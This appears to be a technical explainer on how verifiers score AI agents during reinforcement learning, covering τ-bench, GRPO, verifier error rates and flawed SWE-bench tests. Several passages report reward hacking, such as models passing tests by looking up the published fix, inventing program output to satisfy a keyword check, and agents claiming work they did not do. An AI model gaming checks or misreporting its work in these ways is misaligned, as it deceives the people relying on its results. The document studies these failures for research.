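# Verifiers for training AI agents on long software and office tasks

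## What a verifier does when an agent is trained

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to read files, run commands, query databases and send messages, continuing until it treats the task as finished. Developers improve such agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, each attempt gets a score, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make the behaviour behind high scores more likely. Researchers call the score the reward. They call the model being trained the policy, because it amounts to a rule for choosing the next action. A verifier is the program, model or person that judges whether an attempt succeeded and produces the reward. At this stage of training, the reward is the algorithm's only information about what people wanted, so training can build the verifier's mistakes into the agent's behaviour.

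### One booking through the training loop

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates a small airline for customer requests such as cancelling a booking and refunding the fare to a card. Its database holds 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The agent has a policy document on what it may do and thirteen tools for reading and changing the data. A second language model plays the customer.

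*Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) provides notation for what happens next. The task statement is $T$. The initial state, $E_0$, is the environment before the agent starts, which here is a database in which the booking is active and the card has paid for it. The agent looks up the customer, opens the reservation, checks the rules, asks for confirmation, calls the cancellation tool, issues the refund and reports back. The trajectory, $\tau$, is the record of all those messages, tool calls and tool outputs. The final state, $E_f$, is the environment after the agent stops. If the agent succeeded, $E_f$ contains a cancelled booking and a refund, and nothing else has changed. The verifier takes some or all of these four inputs and returns a reward $R$, in the simplest case 1 for success and 0 for failure.

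A verifier gives more weight to the final state than to the agent's account of it. Zhang and colleagues point out that an agent can write that a booking is cancelled without having cancelled it. Only the database shows whether it did. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the transcript from the outcome for the same reason. In τ-bench, the reward is the product of two checks, one on the final database and one on whether the agent gave the customer the information the task required, so an attempt that fails either check gets zero reward.

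The last step is the update. Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, trained models on these airline tasks. Their policy attempts each task four times. The basic algorithm they build on, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), then compares the attempts with one another:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon}$$

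Here $A_i$ is the advantage of attempt $i$, $R_i$ is its reward, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and sample standard deviation of the four rewards, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If two of the four attempts cancel and refund correctly, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.58, so the successful attempts get +0.87 and the failed ones get −0.87. The algorithm then makes the actions in the successful attempts more probable and those in the failed attempts less probable. Plain GRPO gives every turn of an attempt the same advantage, even if the turn was pointless. If all four attempts pass or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the task.

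If the verifier wrongly fails one of the two good attempts, the mean drops to 0.25 and that attempt's advantage goes from +0.87 to −0.5. The update then pushes the policy away from a correct cancellation.

The training loop can work well when the verdict is sound, but a sound verdict doesn't guarantee it. Modecrua and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model with the final-database check as the only reward, using a variant of GRPO designed for multi-turn conversations. After 60 training steps, its success rate on a separate set of 50 airline tasks rose from 58.0% to 68.0%. Carefully calibrated rewards for individual turns brought it to 69.5%. But 480 steps of plain GRPO with the same kind of outcome reward left the model at 54.0%, below where it started. They also describe a cancellation task in which the customer tries to flatter the agent into bending the rules. The untrained model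 took 56 turns and 27 minutes, and called the cancellation tool with the wrong reservation number. The trained model made both required tool calls correctly in 28 turns and under ten minutes.

### Why mathematics and short programs came first

The name for this style of training, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of open language models. The established method at the time was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a separate reward model, trained on people's preferences, scores each response. RLVR keeps the training objective but swaps the reward model for a function that checks the answer:

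$$v(x, y) = \begin{cases} \alpha & \text{if the response } y \text{ to the prompt } x \text{ is correct} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The Tulu team set $\alpha$ to 10 and subtracted a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. For GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, the verifier only pulls the last number out of the response and compares it with the answer key. The team trained on about 30,000 prompts, half of them mathematics and half instructions with checkable constraints. The 8-billion-parameter model improved from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K and from 42.0% to 43.7% on a harder mathematics set. The 70-billion-parameter model stayed at 93.5% on GSM8K.

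These gains are modest by later standards. In a side experiment, the team added a learned reward model's scores to the exact check, and the results became noisier and the GSM8K scores worse. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, gives reasons to expect this. A program returns the same score every time and takes almost no compute, whereas a learned reward model is an approximation with errors that the policy can learn to exploit.

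Mathematics and programming are still hard, but their problems come with an answer key or a set of tests that somebody prepared in advance. The AI researcher Jason Wei (2025) notes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that a competition problem is trivial to check once you have the answer key. Reading someone's code for errors is tedious, but tests with good coverage can check it in seconds. Somebody has to write the key or the tests only once, and a training run can then use them to check millions of attempts.

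RLVR has since spread well beyond tasks with answer keys. Kyars's reference book *What is RLVR?* extends the term to proofs, tools and agent environments. The Tulu team deliberately left more complex verifiers to later work, and long tasks require them.

### What changes in long work

A piece of office work or a software project usually has many acceptable final states, and a verifier that accepts only one of them will reject good attempts. Yao and colleagues avoided this by wording their tasks so tightly that only one final database could be correct. If an instruction leaves out the preferred payment method, for instance, the simulated customer may answer differently from run to run, so two correct attempts can leave different databases. They drafted each instruction, ran an agent on it, read the trajectory, tightened the wording and tried again. They also ran each of the shop tasks in the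 same benchmark more than 40 times and inspected those with low success rates.

Even a verifier built with that much care has gaps. On a flight-booking task from *τ²-Bench* (2025), the successor to τ-bench, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and so failed the task as written. Anthropic considers the model's solution better for the customer than the expected one, though the airline might disagree. Software tasks allow far more variation in solutions. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), from the Alibaba group that develops the Qwen models, describes tasks in which an agent builds a whole project from a written specification. The specification defines what the software should do but leaves the internal design open, and different designs fail in different edge cases that no fixed set of tests covers.

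An agent can also reach the same final state in many ways. It may open the reservation before or after the customer's profile, and ask one question or five. A verifier that requires a particular sequence of steps will reject sensible work, so τ-bench compares only what the agent changed and ignores how it looked things up.

Then there is variation between runs, which has several sources:

- **The policy** picks its words and actions partly at random.
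- **The other party** varies too. The τ-bench database responds identically to identical calls, but a language model writes the customer's lines afresh each time.
- **Outside services** change or fail: a website alters its stock, a server times out, a software test passes on one run and not on the next.
- **The verifier** may itself be a model that gives different verdicts on the same attempt.
- **The right answer** can move, as it does in research tasks when the underlying facts change.

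This variation has a large effect on results. In 2024, gpt-4o solved about 61% of the τ-bench shop tasks on a single try, but its chance of solving the same task on all eight of eight tries was only about 25%. In training, GRPO needs the policy to vary, because four identical attempts would all earn the same reward and the model would learn nothing from them. Variation from any other source makes the reward depend partly on luck. Of two equally good attempts, one may receive +0.87 and the other −0.87 because one simulated customer stated its request more clearly.

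Requirements that the task doesn't mention are harder to handle than randomness. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, company policy requires an agent handling a refund to get confirmation before paying and to report afterwards. The shop policy in *τ²-Bench* requires the agent to list the details and obtain an explicit yes before any change to the database. But a database comparison cannot detect whether the agent obtained that yes, and Yao and colleagues concede that an attempt may earn the full reward and still break this rule. The gap remains in *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of agent-building tasks that includes an airline agent and keeps the original reward exactly. A model judges whether the agent followed policy, but that judgement has zero weight in the score.

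Those rules are at least written down somewhere. For software tasks drawn from real projects, the Qwen team found that the true intent may depend on conversations held elsewhere, the project's habits or its maintainers' expectations. People often cannot state everything they expect until they see a bad result and realize what they left out.

Finally, the evidence is scattered. In the booking task, the cancellation is in the reservations, the refund is in the payment records, and the customer's consent is in the conversation. Only the trajectory records whether consent came before the refund. Verifiers differ a good deal in how much of this evidence they receive. On *τ²-Bench*, Zhang and colleagues give their verifier the messages and the database from before and after the task. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of bug fixes from open-source projects, the verifier gets the repaired code but no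 record of how the agent produced it.

### The test oracle problem

Software engineers met this difficulty long before anyone trained a language model. Running a program on an input is usually easy, but it can be hard to tell whether the output is right. The procedure that decides this has been called a test oracle since William Howden's work in 1978. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a review of recent research, illustrates the problem with a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. For 1900, the function returns "false". To confirm that this is correct, the oracle needs some source for the rule that century years are not leap years unless they are divisible by 400.

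*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) gives the standard account. It defines an oracle as a function that accepts or rejects a sequence of inputs and observations. Observations can include the state of a database, so the definition covers the booking task. The paper compares a real oracle $D$ with a perfect one, the ground truth $G$. $D$ is sound if everything it accepts is correct according to $G$, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. A sound verifier therefore never passes an attempt that did not do the task (a false acceptance), and a complete one never rejects an attempt that did (a false rejection). Barr and colleagues hold that an oracle cannot in general be both, so it is important in practice to measure both error rates.

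When specifications and automatic checks run out, the last resort in their account is a person who knows the informal expectations. However, *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) calls it unreasonable to assume that a piece of software has a single true oracle, since one engineer's idea of correct behaviour may differ from another's, or from a user's. A verifier for agents is also harder to write than an ordinary test, because its author has to write it before the attempts it will judge exist, while a test's author usually has a program to run it on.

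### Cheap, faithful and robust

The Qwen team groups these difficulties into three requirements for a verifier. It must be scalable, using little enough compute to run on the large number of attempts that training produces. It must be faithful, so that its verdict reflects what the user wanted rather than a narrow proxy for it. It must also be robust, so that its verdict stays correct on unusual attempts and as the policy gets better at earning reward.

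According to the team, most existing verifiers have two of the three properties. Software tests are cheap to run and fairly robust, but they check only a small part of what the user meant. Language models acting as judges are also cheap to run and can assess much more of the user's intent, but the agent being trained learns to exploit them as it improves. Expert reviewers are faithful and robust, but there will never be enough of them. This scheme is useful but a little too simple. It overstates the robustness of tests, since the same team caught its own models passing them by looking up the published fix, a form of reward hacking (earning the reward without doing the task as intended). Expert reviews are also less faithful when experts disagree about what good work looks like.

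The team goes further and concludes from this that, for today's coding agents, checking a solution has become harder than producing one. That reverses an old intuition in computing, which Wei's essay explains well. A sudoku takes much longer to solve than to check. Some questions require a search through hundreds of websites, but anyone can check a proposed answer directly. Wei also proposes a "verifier's law", according to which the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. The ideal task has an agreed standard of correctness and a check that is fast, can run on many attempts at once and closely tracks quality, preferably by measuring degrees of success and not just pass or fail.

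Wei does not claim that checking a task is always easier than doing it. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to verify as to do, and checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it. His least convincing example of easy checking is a website like Instagram, which takes engineers years to build, though he says any layperson can quickly see that it works. A layperson can see that the page loads, but faults in form validation or navigation may appear only when somebody operates it. The Qwen team's checklists for judging even much smaller web projects average 25.9 items each.

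Wei and the Qwen team disagree less than it seems, because they measure different things. Wei mostly counts the time one check takes after the preparation is done, while the Qwen team asks whether the verdict can be trusted, preparation included. The older view still holds for puzzles with explicit constraints, mathematics with a known final answer, short programs with thorough tests, and office tasks whose author has specified a single correct final state. It fails for whole software projects built from a loose specification and for work whose quality depends on taste or on facts that someone would have to look up one by one.

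In the airline booking task, a program can compare two databases far faster than any agent can work out which reservation to cancel. But to confirm that the customer understood and agreed to the terms before the money moved, the verifier has to read the conversation and interpret it about as well as the agent should have.

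## Measuring a verifier's errors and what they do to training

A verifier can pass bad work or fail good work, and a single accuracy figure hides which of the two it does. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 attempts at tasks like the airline booking and gets 100 of them right. The verifier accepts 90 of the correct attempts and 45 of the wrong ones:

| | Correct attempts | Wrong attempts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
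| Verifier accepts | 90 | 45 | 135 |
| Verifier rejects | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Most of the usual metrics are fractions of this table:

- The true acceptance rate, or recall, is the share of correct attempts that the verifier accepts: 90/100 = 90%.
- The false rejection rate is the rest of the correct attempts: 10/100 = 10%.
- The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong attempts that the verifier accepts: 45/900 = 5%.
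- Precision is the share of accepted attempts that are correct: 90/135 = 67%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.67 × 0.90 / (0.67 + 0.90) = 0.77. It is low if either of them is low.

Cohen's kappa corrects the agreement between the verifier and the true labels for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, (90 + 855)/1,000 = 94.5%, which is also the verifier's accuracy. $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the verifier accepted 135 attempts at random, which is 0.135 × 0.10 + 0.865 × 0.90 = 0.792. Kappa is therefore 0.74. A verifier that rejected everything would have 90% accuracy on these attempts and a kappa of 0. Zhang and colleagues, who use kappa to score the verifiers their system writes, count a missing verdict as wrong, which penalizes a verifier that crashes.

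Published error rates can have different denominators, so it helps to check which one a paper uses. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026), on finding verifier faults before training, divides false acceptances by all wrong attempts, which here gives 5%. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) also uses the share of accepted attempts that are wrong, which here is 33%.

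### Why the agent's success rate matters

The 90% and the 5% describe the verifier. Precision also depends on how often the agent succeeds. If $\pi$ is the share of attempts that are correct, $t$ the true acceptance rate and $f$ the false acceptance rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{t\pi}{t\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

The same verifier looks very different as $\pi$ changes:

| Correct attempts | Accuracy | Precision | F1 | Kappa |
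|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 92.5% | 95% | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| 1 in 10 | 94.5% | 67% | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| 1 in 100 | 95.0% | 15% | 0.26 | 0.25 |

As correct attempts become rarer, the verifier's accuracy rises slightly but its precision falls sharply. When one attempt in a hundred is correct, more than five out of six rewards go to failed attempts. Success rates are often this low at the start of training on long tasks, so precision is lowest when the policy has the most to learn.

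A verifier's precision can also rise merely because the policy improves. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) make this point in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* about two model judges, each of which they had used to train a separate policy. To compare two verifiers fairly, you have to run both on the same attempts.

Even the two underlying rates can change with the model being checked. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, cites a verifier that works without a reference answer and caught 68% of the wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one. A verifier whose rejections are reliable can also miss most wrong answers. In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, a language model checking its own answers to olympiad problems was almost always right when it rejected one, but it flagged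 only 9–13% of the wrong answers, while public tests for code flagged 82–91%.

### A test set for the verifier

To measure these rates, a developer needs attempts whose correctness doesn't depend on the verifier's opinion. Zhang and colleagues build most of theirs from the reference solution, the attempt supplied with the task as known to be correct. For a booking task, the set would contain:

- The reference solution, which cancels the booking and refunds the fare. It must pass.
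- An attempt that does nothing. It must fail.
- Near-misses, which leave out one step or shift one value slightly, for instance by refunding the wrong amount. They must fail.
- Equivalents, which add something harmless such as an extra look-up. They must pass, and they expose a verifier that is too strict.

For tasks that produce files, they also corrupt one output file in the reference's final state. They multiply its first number by 1.1, remove a field, cut off the last tenth of the file, empty it, or change a ">=" in the code to ">". The corrupted file sometimes still satisfies the task, so somebody has to check whether it does.

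These attempts are easy to make, but real agents fail in less orderly ways, and Zhang and colleagues concede that real attempts may be harder to judge. The set therefore also needs real attempts labelled by people. In *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, Xin (2026) had reviewers label 5,556 mathematical answers, chosen by answer type and by whether several automatic checkers agreed. Sampling disputed cases uses reviewers' time well, but it changes the success rate from that of real training, so a verifier's precision on the sample doesn't carry over to training. Two reviewers independently labelled 200 of the answers and agreed on every one. Xin notes that this is unusually good, and agreement on office work will probably be lower.

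A stricter automatic test is a poor substitute for human review when measuring a verifier's errors. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026; not the Zhang of the Veritas paper) collected 2,821 programs that passed a task's original tests but failed a much larger set of tests. On inspection, only 47.6% of the programs were verifiably wrong.

The number of verdicts checked also matters. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found no errors in 100 of their judge's verdicts and correctly concluded only that the error rate was probably below 3%. Likewise, a verifier that accepts none of 100 wrong attempts probably has a false acceptance rate below 3%. But if the agent succeeds once in a hundred tries and the verifier accepts 90% of correct work, a false acceptance rate of 3% would mean a precision of only 23%. Lowering the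 bound to 0.3% takes about 1,000 wrong attempts with no false acceptance.

### Five certification gates

The test set can be faulty too. Before Zhang and colleagues trust a benchmark's own verifier on a task, they put the verifier and the test attempts through five gates:

1. The verifier accepts the reference solution. If it doesn't, the cause may be the environment. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line tasks, the reference failed or got no verdict in their setup on 32 of 66 tasks, and one more environment would not build. They excluded these tasks without blaming the verifier.
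2. The verifier accepts some attempts and rejects others. This catches one that always returns the same answer.
3. When someone deletes one check from the verifier, at least one attempt exposes the deletion. Otherwise the set never tested that check. Software engineers know the idea as mutation testing.
4. A person examines every attempt whose verdict contradicts its intended label, and decides whether the attempt or the verifier is at fault. Nobody may simply drop the awkward cases.
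5. Three runs give the same verdicts. Two of 140 bug-fixing tasks failed here. On MCP-Atlas, a tool-use benchmark with a model as judge, the verdict changed on identical input in 72 of 500 tasks.

The fourth gate makes a large difference to the error count. The Terminal-Bench tests accepted 44 of 133 attempts made by cutting or corrupting part of the reference, but 34 of those 44 still met every requirement, some of them because the cut had removed only a printed message. The other 10 exposed real defects in the tests.

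The team tested the official verifier on the 146 airline and banking tasks in *τ²-Bench*. It classified every constructed attempt correctly on 89 tasks. On another 33, it rejected the do-nothing attempt but accepted at least one near-miss, and it caught only 53% of near-misses on average. On the remaining 24, the correct actions leave the database unchanged, so an agent that does nothing passes the database comparison. Of these tasks, 23 have no other check, so an agent that does nothing gets full marks.

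Passing the gates is necessary for trusting a verifier, but not sufficient. They show that it can separate the attempts somebody thought to build. (On Terminal-Bench and a similar set of science tasks, the team ran only the first, second and fourth gates.)

### One group of eight attempts

Now put the errors into the training loop. The policy makes eight attempts at a task and one is correct. With the advantage formula from the booking example, the verdicts lead to these advantages:

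| Verdicts | Correct attempt | Wrongly accepted attempt | Each other attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| All right | +2.47 | none | −0.35 |
| One wrong attempt also accepted | +1.62 | +1.62 | −0.54 |
| Correct attempt rejected, none accepted | 0 | none | 0 |
| Correct attempt rejected, one wrong attempt accepted | −0.35 | +2.47 | −0.35 |

In the second row, the update reinforces the failure and the success equally. In the third, the policy has found a solution but learns nothing from it. The last row is the worst because the update reinforces only the failure.

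Suppose the verifier accepts 90% of correct attempts and 5% of failed ones, and its errors are independent. In groups of eight attempts with exactly one correct, it judges all eight correctly 63% of the time. It rewards the correct attempt and at least one failure in 27% of groups, no attempts in 7%, and only failures in 3%.

Groups with no correct attempt are a bigger worry. They should produce no training signal, but in 34% of them the verifier accepts at least one failure. If it accepts exactly one, that failure gets the full +2.47 advantage. At a success rate of one in a hundred, 92% of groups contain no correct attempt, so most of the training signal is error. Late in training, false rejections become the problem. When all eight attempts are correct, the same verifier rejects at least one 57% of the time.

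### Random errors and patterned errors

An agent can still learn from an error-prone verifier if the errors are unrelated to how the agent behaved, because they cancel out over many groups.

Let $r$ be 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one, and let $\tilde r$ be the verdict. The verifier accepts a wrong attempt with probability $a$ and rejects a correct one with probability $b$, whatever the attempt looks like. The average verdict is then $a$ for wrong attempts and $1-b$ for correct ones, or in one line:

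$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r] = a + (1-a-b)\,r$$

Every attempt in the group gets the same constant $a$, so it disappears when the algorithm subtracts the group mean:

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r_i - \bar{\tilde r}] = J\,(r_i - \bar r), \qquad J = 1-a-b$$

The update weights each attempt by this difference, so on average it points in the same direction as it would with perfect verdicts but is $J$ times as long. $J$ is Youden's index, the true acceptance rate minus the false acceptance rate. For the example verifier, $J$ is 0.85.

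Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, include the division by the standard deviation and follow the whole course of training. If $p$ is the probability that the policy produces a wrong attempt, their simplest model gives

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the verdicts. With a positive $J$, wrong attempts die out. At $J=0$ the policy drifts, and with a negative $J$ it learns to fail. Errors change how fast the policy learns and, as long as $J$ stays positive, not where it ends up.

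False acceptances inflate the $\sigma$ in that formula, which weakens the signal more when correct attempts are rarer. When one attempt in ten is correct, the example verifier keeps about 75% of the signal that a perfect one would give. When one in a hundred is correct, it keeps only about 36%.

Suppose the table of 1,000 attempts stays the same, but the verifier accepts different failures because it never checks the payment records. All 45 false acceptances are now attempts that cancel the booking but omit the refund, and the verifier accepts every attempt of that kind. The mean reward is still 0.135. Correct attempts average 0.90, which is 0.765 above the mean. The attempts without a refund average 1.0, which is 0.865 above the mean, so each of them gets a bigger push than a correct attempt does on average.

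With scattered errors, the average failure would have been 0.085 below the mean, and training would have suppressed it. Yet precision, recall, F1, kappa and $J$ are the same in both cases. A kind of attempt becomes more common whenever the verifier accepts it more often than it accepts the policy's average attempt, and as it spreads, the false acceptance rate rises.

### How much error training tolerates

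The evidence comes mostly from mathematics and short programs. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a model, 44 use one from the Qwen family. They found no studies of a verifier for agents during training, so any figure for tolerable verifier error is a guess when applied to long tasks.

Rad and colleagues tested their theory by training a 3-billion-parameter model on 10,239 Python problems, with groups of eight attempts. They flipped the tests' verdicts at chosen rates and ran each setting five times, for 1,410 steps. The untrained model solved about 12.8% of the held-out problems. Training with perfect verdicts raised this to 20.8%, and training with a $J$ of 0.7 raised it to 18.6%. At $J=0$ the model reached 13.4%, and at $J=-0.1$ it fell to 0.16%. The sign of $J$ mattered as predicted, but the noisy runs were still behind when training stopped, so the experiment doesn't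 show that they would have caught up.

Plesner and colleagues report more tolerance for verifier errors. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and inverted the test results of randomly chosen groups. Inverting up to 20% of groups kept the average score within one point of clean training, and inverting 30% lowered it by two points. The uncertainty is large because there were 90 validation problems. At 20%, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

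Inverting a whole group is also a relatively mild error. It turns every advantage $A$ into $-A$, so the order of attempts within the group is either kept or fully reversed. If groups are inverted with probability $q$, a fraction $1-2q$ of the signal survives on average. When the team instead inverted single attempts at a rate of 10%, the best score was 0.864, compared with 0.891 for whole groups at the same rate and 0.900 with no errors.

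Real errors probably lie in between. Xin examined 24,998 groups of eight mathematical answers and found that a checker's errors within a group had a correlation of 0.53. Eight verdicts with that correlation give about as much information on the error rate as 1.7 independent ones. Some of the correlation may only reflect the difficulty of the problem, which is the same for all eight attempts.

Zhu and Kang, by contrast, argue that earlier work was mistaken in reporting that models learn well even from answer keys that are entirely wrong. They checked 20 of the supposedly wrong answers in one such data set and found that 8 were right. They then removed every correct answer they could find, 16.4% of the data, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the rest. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, it scored 9 points below a model trained on clean data and no better than one rewarded only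 for putting its answer in a box. The loss across benchmarks grew steadily, from 1.5% with a tenth of the answers wrong to 9.8% with all of them wrong.

In a sample of 600 database-query tasks from a widely used collection, 62% of the reference answers needed correcting. Training on the original answers instead of the corrected ones lowered five models' accuracy by 5% to 12%.

These results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Plesner and colleagues drew new random errors each time the policy attempted a problem. A wrong answer key repeats the same error every time, and if a model wrote the key, it rewards mistakes that models tend to make. This is the patterned case from the derivation. Gupta and Joshi reconcile most of the literature this way, but not all. They cite one study in which a Qwen model reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards flipped on 40% of questions, against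 75.9% without flips. In the same study, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped, where $J$ is 0.4 and theory predicts only slower learning.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted systematic errors in a verifier. They trained models to add and subtract decimal numbers while the verifier accepted any response that contained a certain word. Gupta and Joshi report that the run without these errors ended at 85.6% correct. When the word was "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. When it was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, because the model learned to write something that looked like code and then make up the output.

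The outcome of training depended less on the verifier's initial error rate than on how common the rewarded behaviour was at the start and whether it went along with correct answers. In one comparison, a verifier that accepted roughly right answers on only one side of the true value led to a worse outcome than one that accepted them on both sides, even though it accepted half the range of wrong answers. False rejections that followed a pattern did far less damage. When the verifier rejected every response in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved as usual.

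A persistent false acceptance is harmless, at least for a while, if the policy can't learn to exploit it consistently. Zhang trained two versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on MBPP for 400 steps, one rewarded using the original three or so tests per task and the other using about a hundred extra ones. The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but the two versions ended only 0.20 points apart on held-out tasks, and the share of false acceptances didn't grow. The wrong programs were varied, and the untrained model already wrote them, so there was no single exploit to learn. Sampling 16 solutions per task before training predicted which tasks would have false acceptances, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

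In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) looked for a measurement that predicts trouble in training better than an error rate does. Their 4-billion-parameter model had to explain why an access-control policy allowed or blocked a request, a task where a program can compute the true reasons exactly. Before training, they recorded how often each of several flawed verifiers preferred the worse of two explanations, counting each tie as half an error. They call this the selection error.

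A verifier that checked only the allow-or-block decision scored 0.504, no better than chance. Almost from the start of training, it gave every attempt full marks, and 137 of 150 steps provided no training signal. Another verifier, with a selection error of 0.208, checked whether the cited reasons were enough to justify the decision and ignored any irrelevant ones. The policy learned to cite everything, and its reward reached 0.940 while its true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on exact verdicts raised the true score to 0.871. The same kinds of failure occurred in other models and setups, but the amount of damage varied, so selection error can indicate a problem but not how severe it will be.

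Researchers also disagree about whether false rejections or false acceptances do more harm. At a $J$ of 0.3, Rad and colleagues' model reached 16.0% when all the errors were false rejections and 14.6% when they were all false acceptances. In *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 48.4 on six benchmarks with clean verdicts, 47.8 with 10% false rejections and 46.8 with 10% false acceptances. But Arunkumar and colleagues cite a study on school mathematics in which false rejections did more harm.

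The success rate may explain the difference. In Rad and colleagues' formula, the more damaging error at a given $J$ is the one that affects the larger group of attempts, so false acceptances do more damage when most attempts are incorrect. With 13% of attempts correct and a $J$ of 0.3, a verifier that only makes false rejections leaves more than twice as much signal as one that only makes false acceptances. With 80% correct, the verifier that only makes false acceptances leaves more signal. Most early attempts at long agent tasks fail, so false acceptances are likely to be the more damaging error until the agent succeeds about half the time.

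## Scoring code changes with tests, and with models that do not run the code

For software tasks, the usual verifier is a set of tests that the project's developers wrote. Most of these tests come from GitHub, a website where open-source projects keep their code. A user who finds a bug or wants a feature describes it in a post called an issue. A developer with a solution opens a pull request, which proposes a change to the code, and maintainers merge the change if they approve. A merged pull request therefore contains most of what a training task needs: a description of the problem, a working solution and, often, new tests that confirm it.

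### From a pull request to a training task

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, set the pattern that later datasets follow. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and reduced them to 2,294 tasks:

1. They kept merged pull requests that resolved an issue and also changed the project's test files.
2. They restored each repository (the project's complete set of files) to its state before the fix.
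3. They added only the new tests and ran them, then added the rest of the pull request and ran them again.
4. They kept the task if at least one test went from failing to passing, and dropped it if the code would not install or run.

The agent receives the text of the issue and the old repository, but not the tests. It produces a patch, a file listing the lines to add and remove. The verifier applies the patch and runs two groups of tests. The fail-to-pass tests, $F$, failed before the developer's fix and passed after it, so they check whether the agent solved the problem. The regression tests, $P$, passed both before and after, so they check whether the agent broke anything else. The reward is all or nothing, both in the benchmark and in training recipes such as *SWE-Master* (2026):

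$$R = \prod_{t \,\in\, F \cup P} \mathbb{1}[\,t \text{ passes}\,]$$

A single unfair test makes this product zero, even if every other test passes. Few of the tests check whether the issue is fixed. The median task has 51 regression tests, but 60% of tasks have only one fail-to-pass test.

Getting old code to run takes a lot of work. Each repository needs software libraries from its own period, so engineers package it in a Docker image, a self-contained system with everything the code depends on. *SWE-Factory* (2025) used a group of model-driven agents to do this automatically. They produced valid tasks from only 40% of the issues (269 of 671), though the average cost was negligible, at about 4.5 cents per task.

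*R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) can build a task from any recorded change to the code, so it does not depend on issues. A model writes tests if the developer supplied none, and writes the problem description from the failing tests. This produced more than 8,100 tasks. An agent trained on 400 trajectories from such tasks solved 27.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 28.0% for one trained on 400 from real issues.

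Before a coding task enters training, its tests normally have to fail on the broken code and pass on the repaired code. In *The Verification Horizon*, an agent keeps repairing the test script until it meets both conditions. These conditions check the tests against only the broken code and the reference solution, so they don't show whether the tests would accept a correct patch written differently.

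### Tests that are too narrow or too wide

One SWE-bench Verified task comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code and can draw diagrams of a program's classes. A user filed an issue because the diagrams ignored type hints, which programmers write to state what kind of value a variable holds. The developer's fix added a helper function, `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name although the issue never mentions it. A patch that corrects the diagrams but has no function of that name fails with an import error before the tests start. *SWE-Factory* recommends excluding tasks whose tests cannot run before the fix, because they make models look worse than they are.

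A task from sympy, a library for symbolic mathematics, has the opposite fault. The original pull request fixed three issues with a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic. The task description covers only one of them, a missing root at zero, but the tests cover all three. Models often fix the described problem correctly and then fail the tests for the other two.

Both examples come from OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). OpenAI had already screened the benchmark's tasks in 2024, when three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 of the original tasks and OpenAI kept the best 500. For the new audit, published in February 2026, at least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests were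 too narrow and required details of one particular implementation. In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for behaviour that was not in the task description. The other 5.1% had assorted problems.

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks in the audit, which OpenAI picked because a strong model, o3, failed to solve them consistently. Unfair tests are one reason models fail, so this selection concentrated the flaws. The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of all 500. Even if the other 362 are perfect, that is more than the 5–10% in an earlier estimate that Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* quotes. Some of those 362 may also have tests that check too little, which this audit could hardly detect. Such tests make a task easy to pass, so o3 would have solved it consistently and the audit would have left it out.

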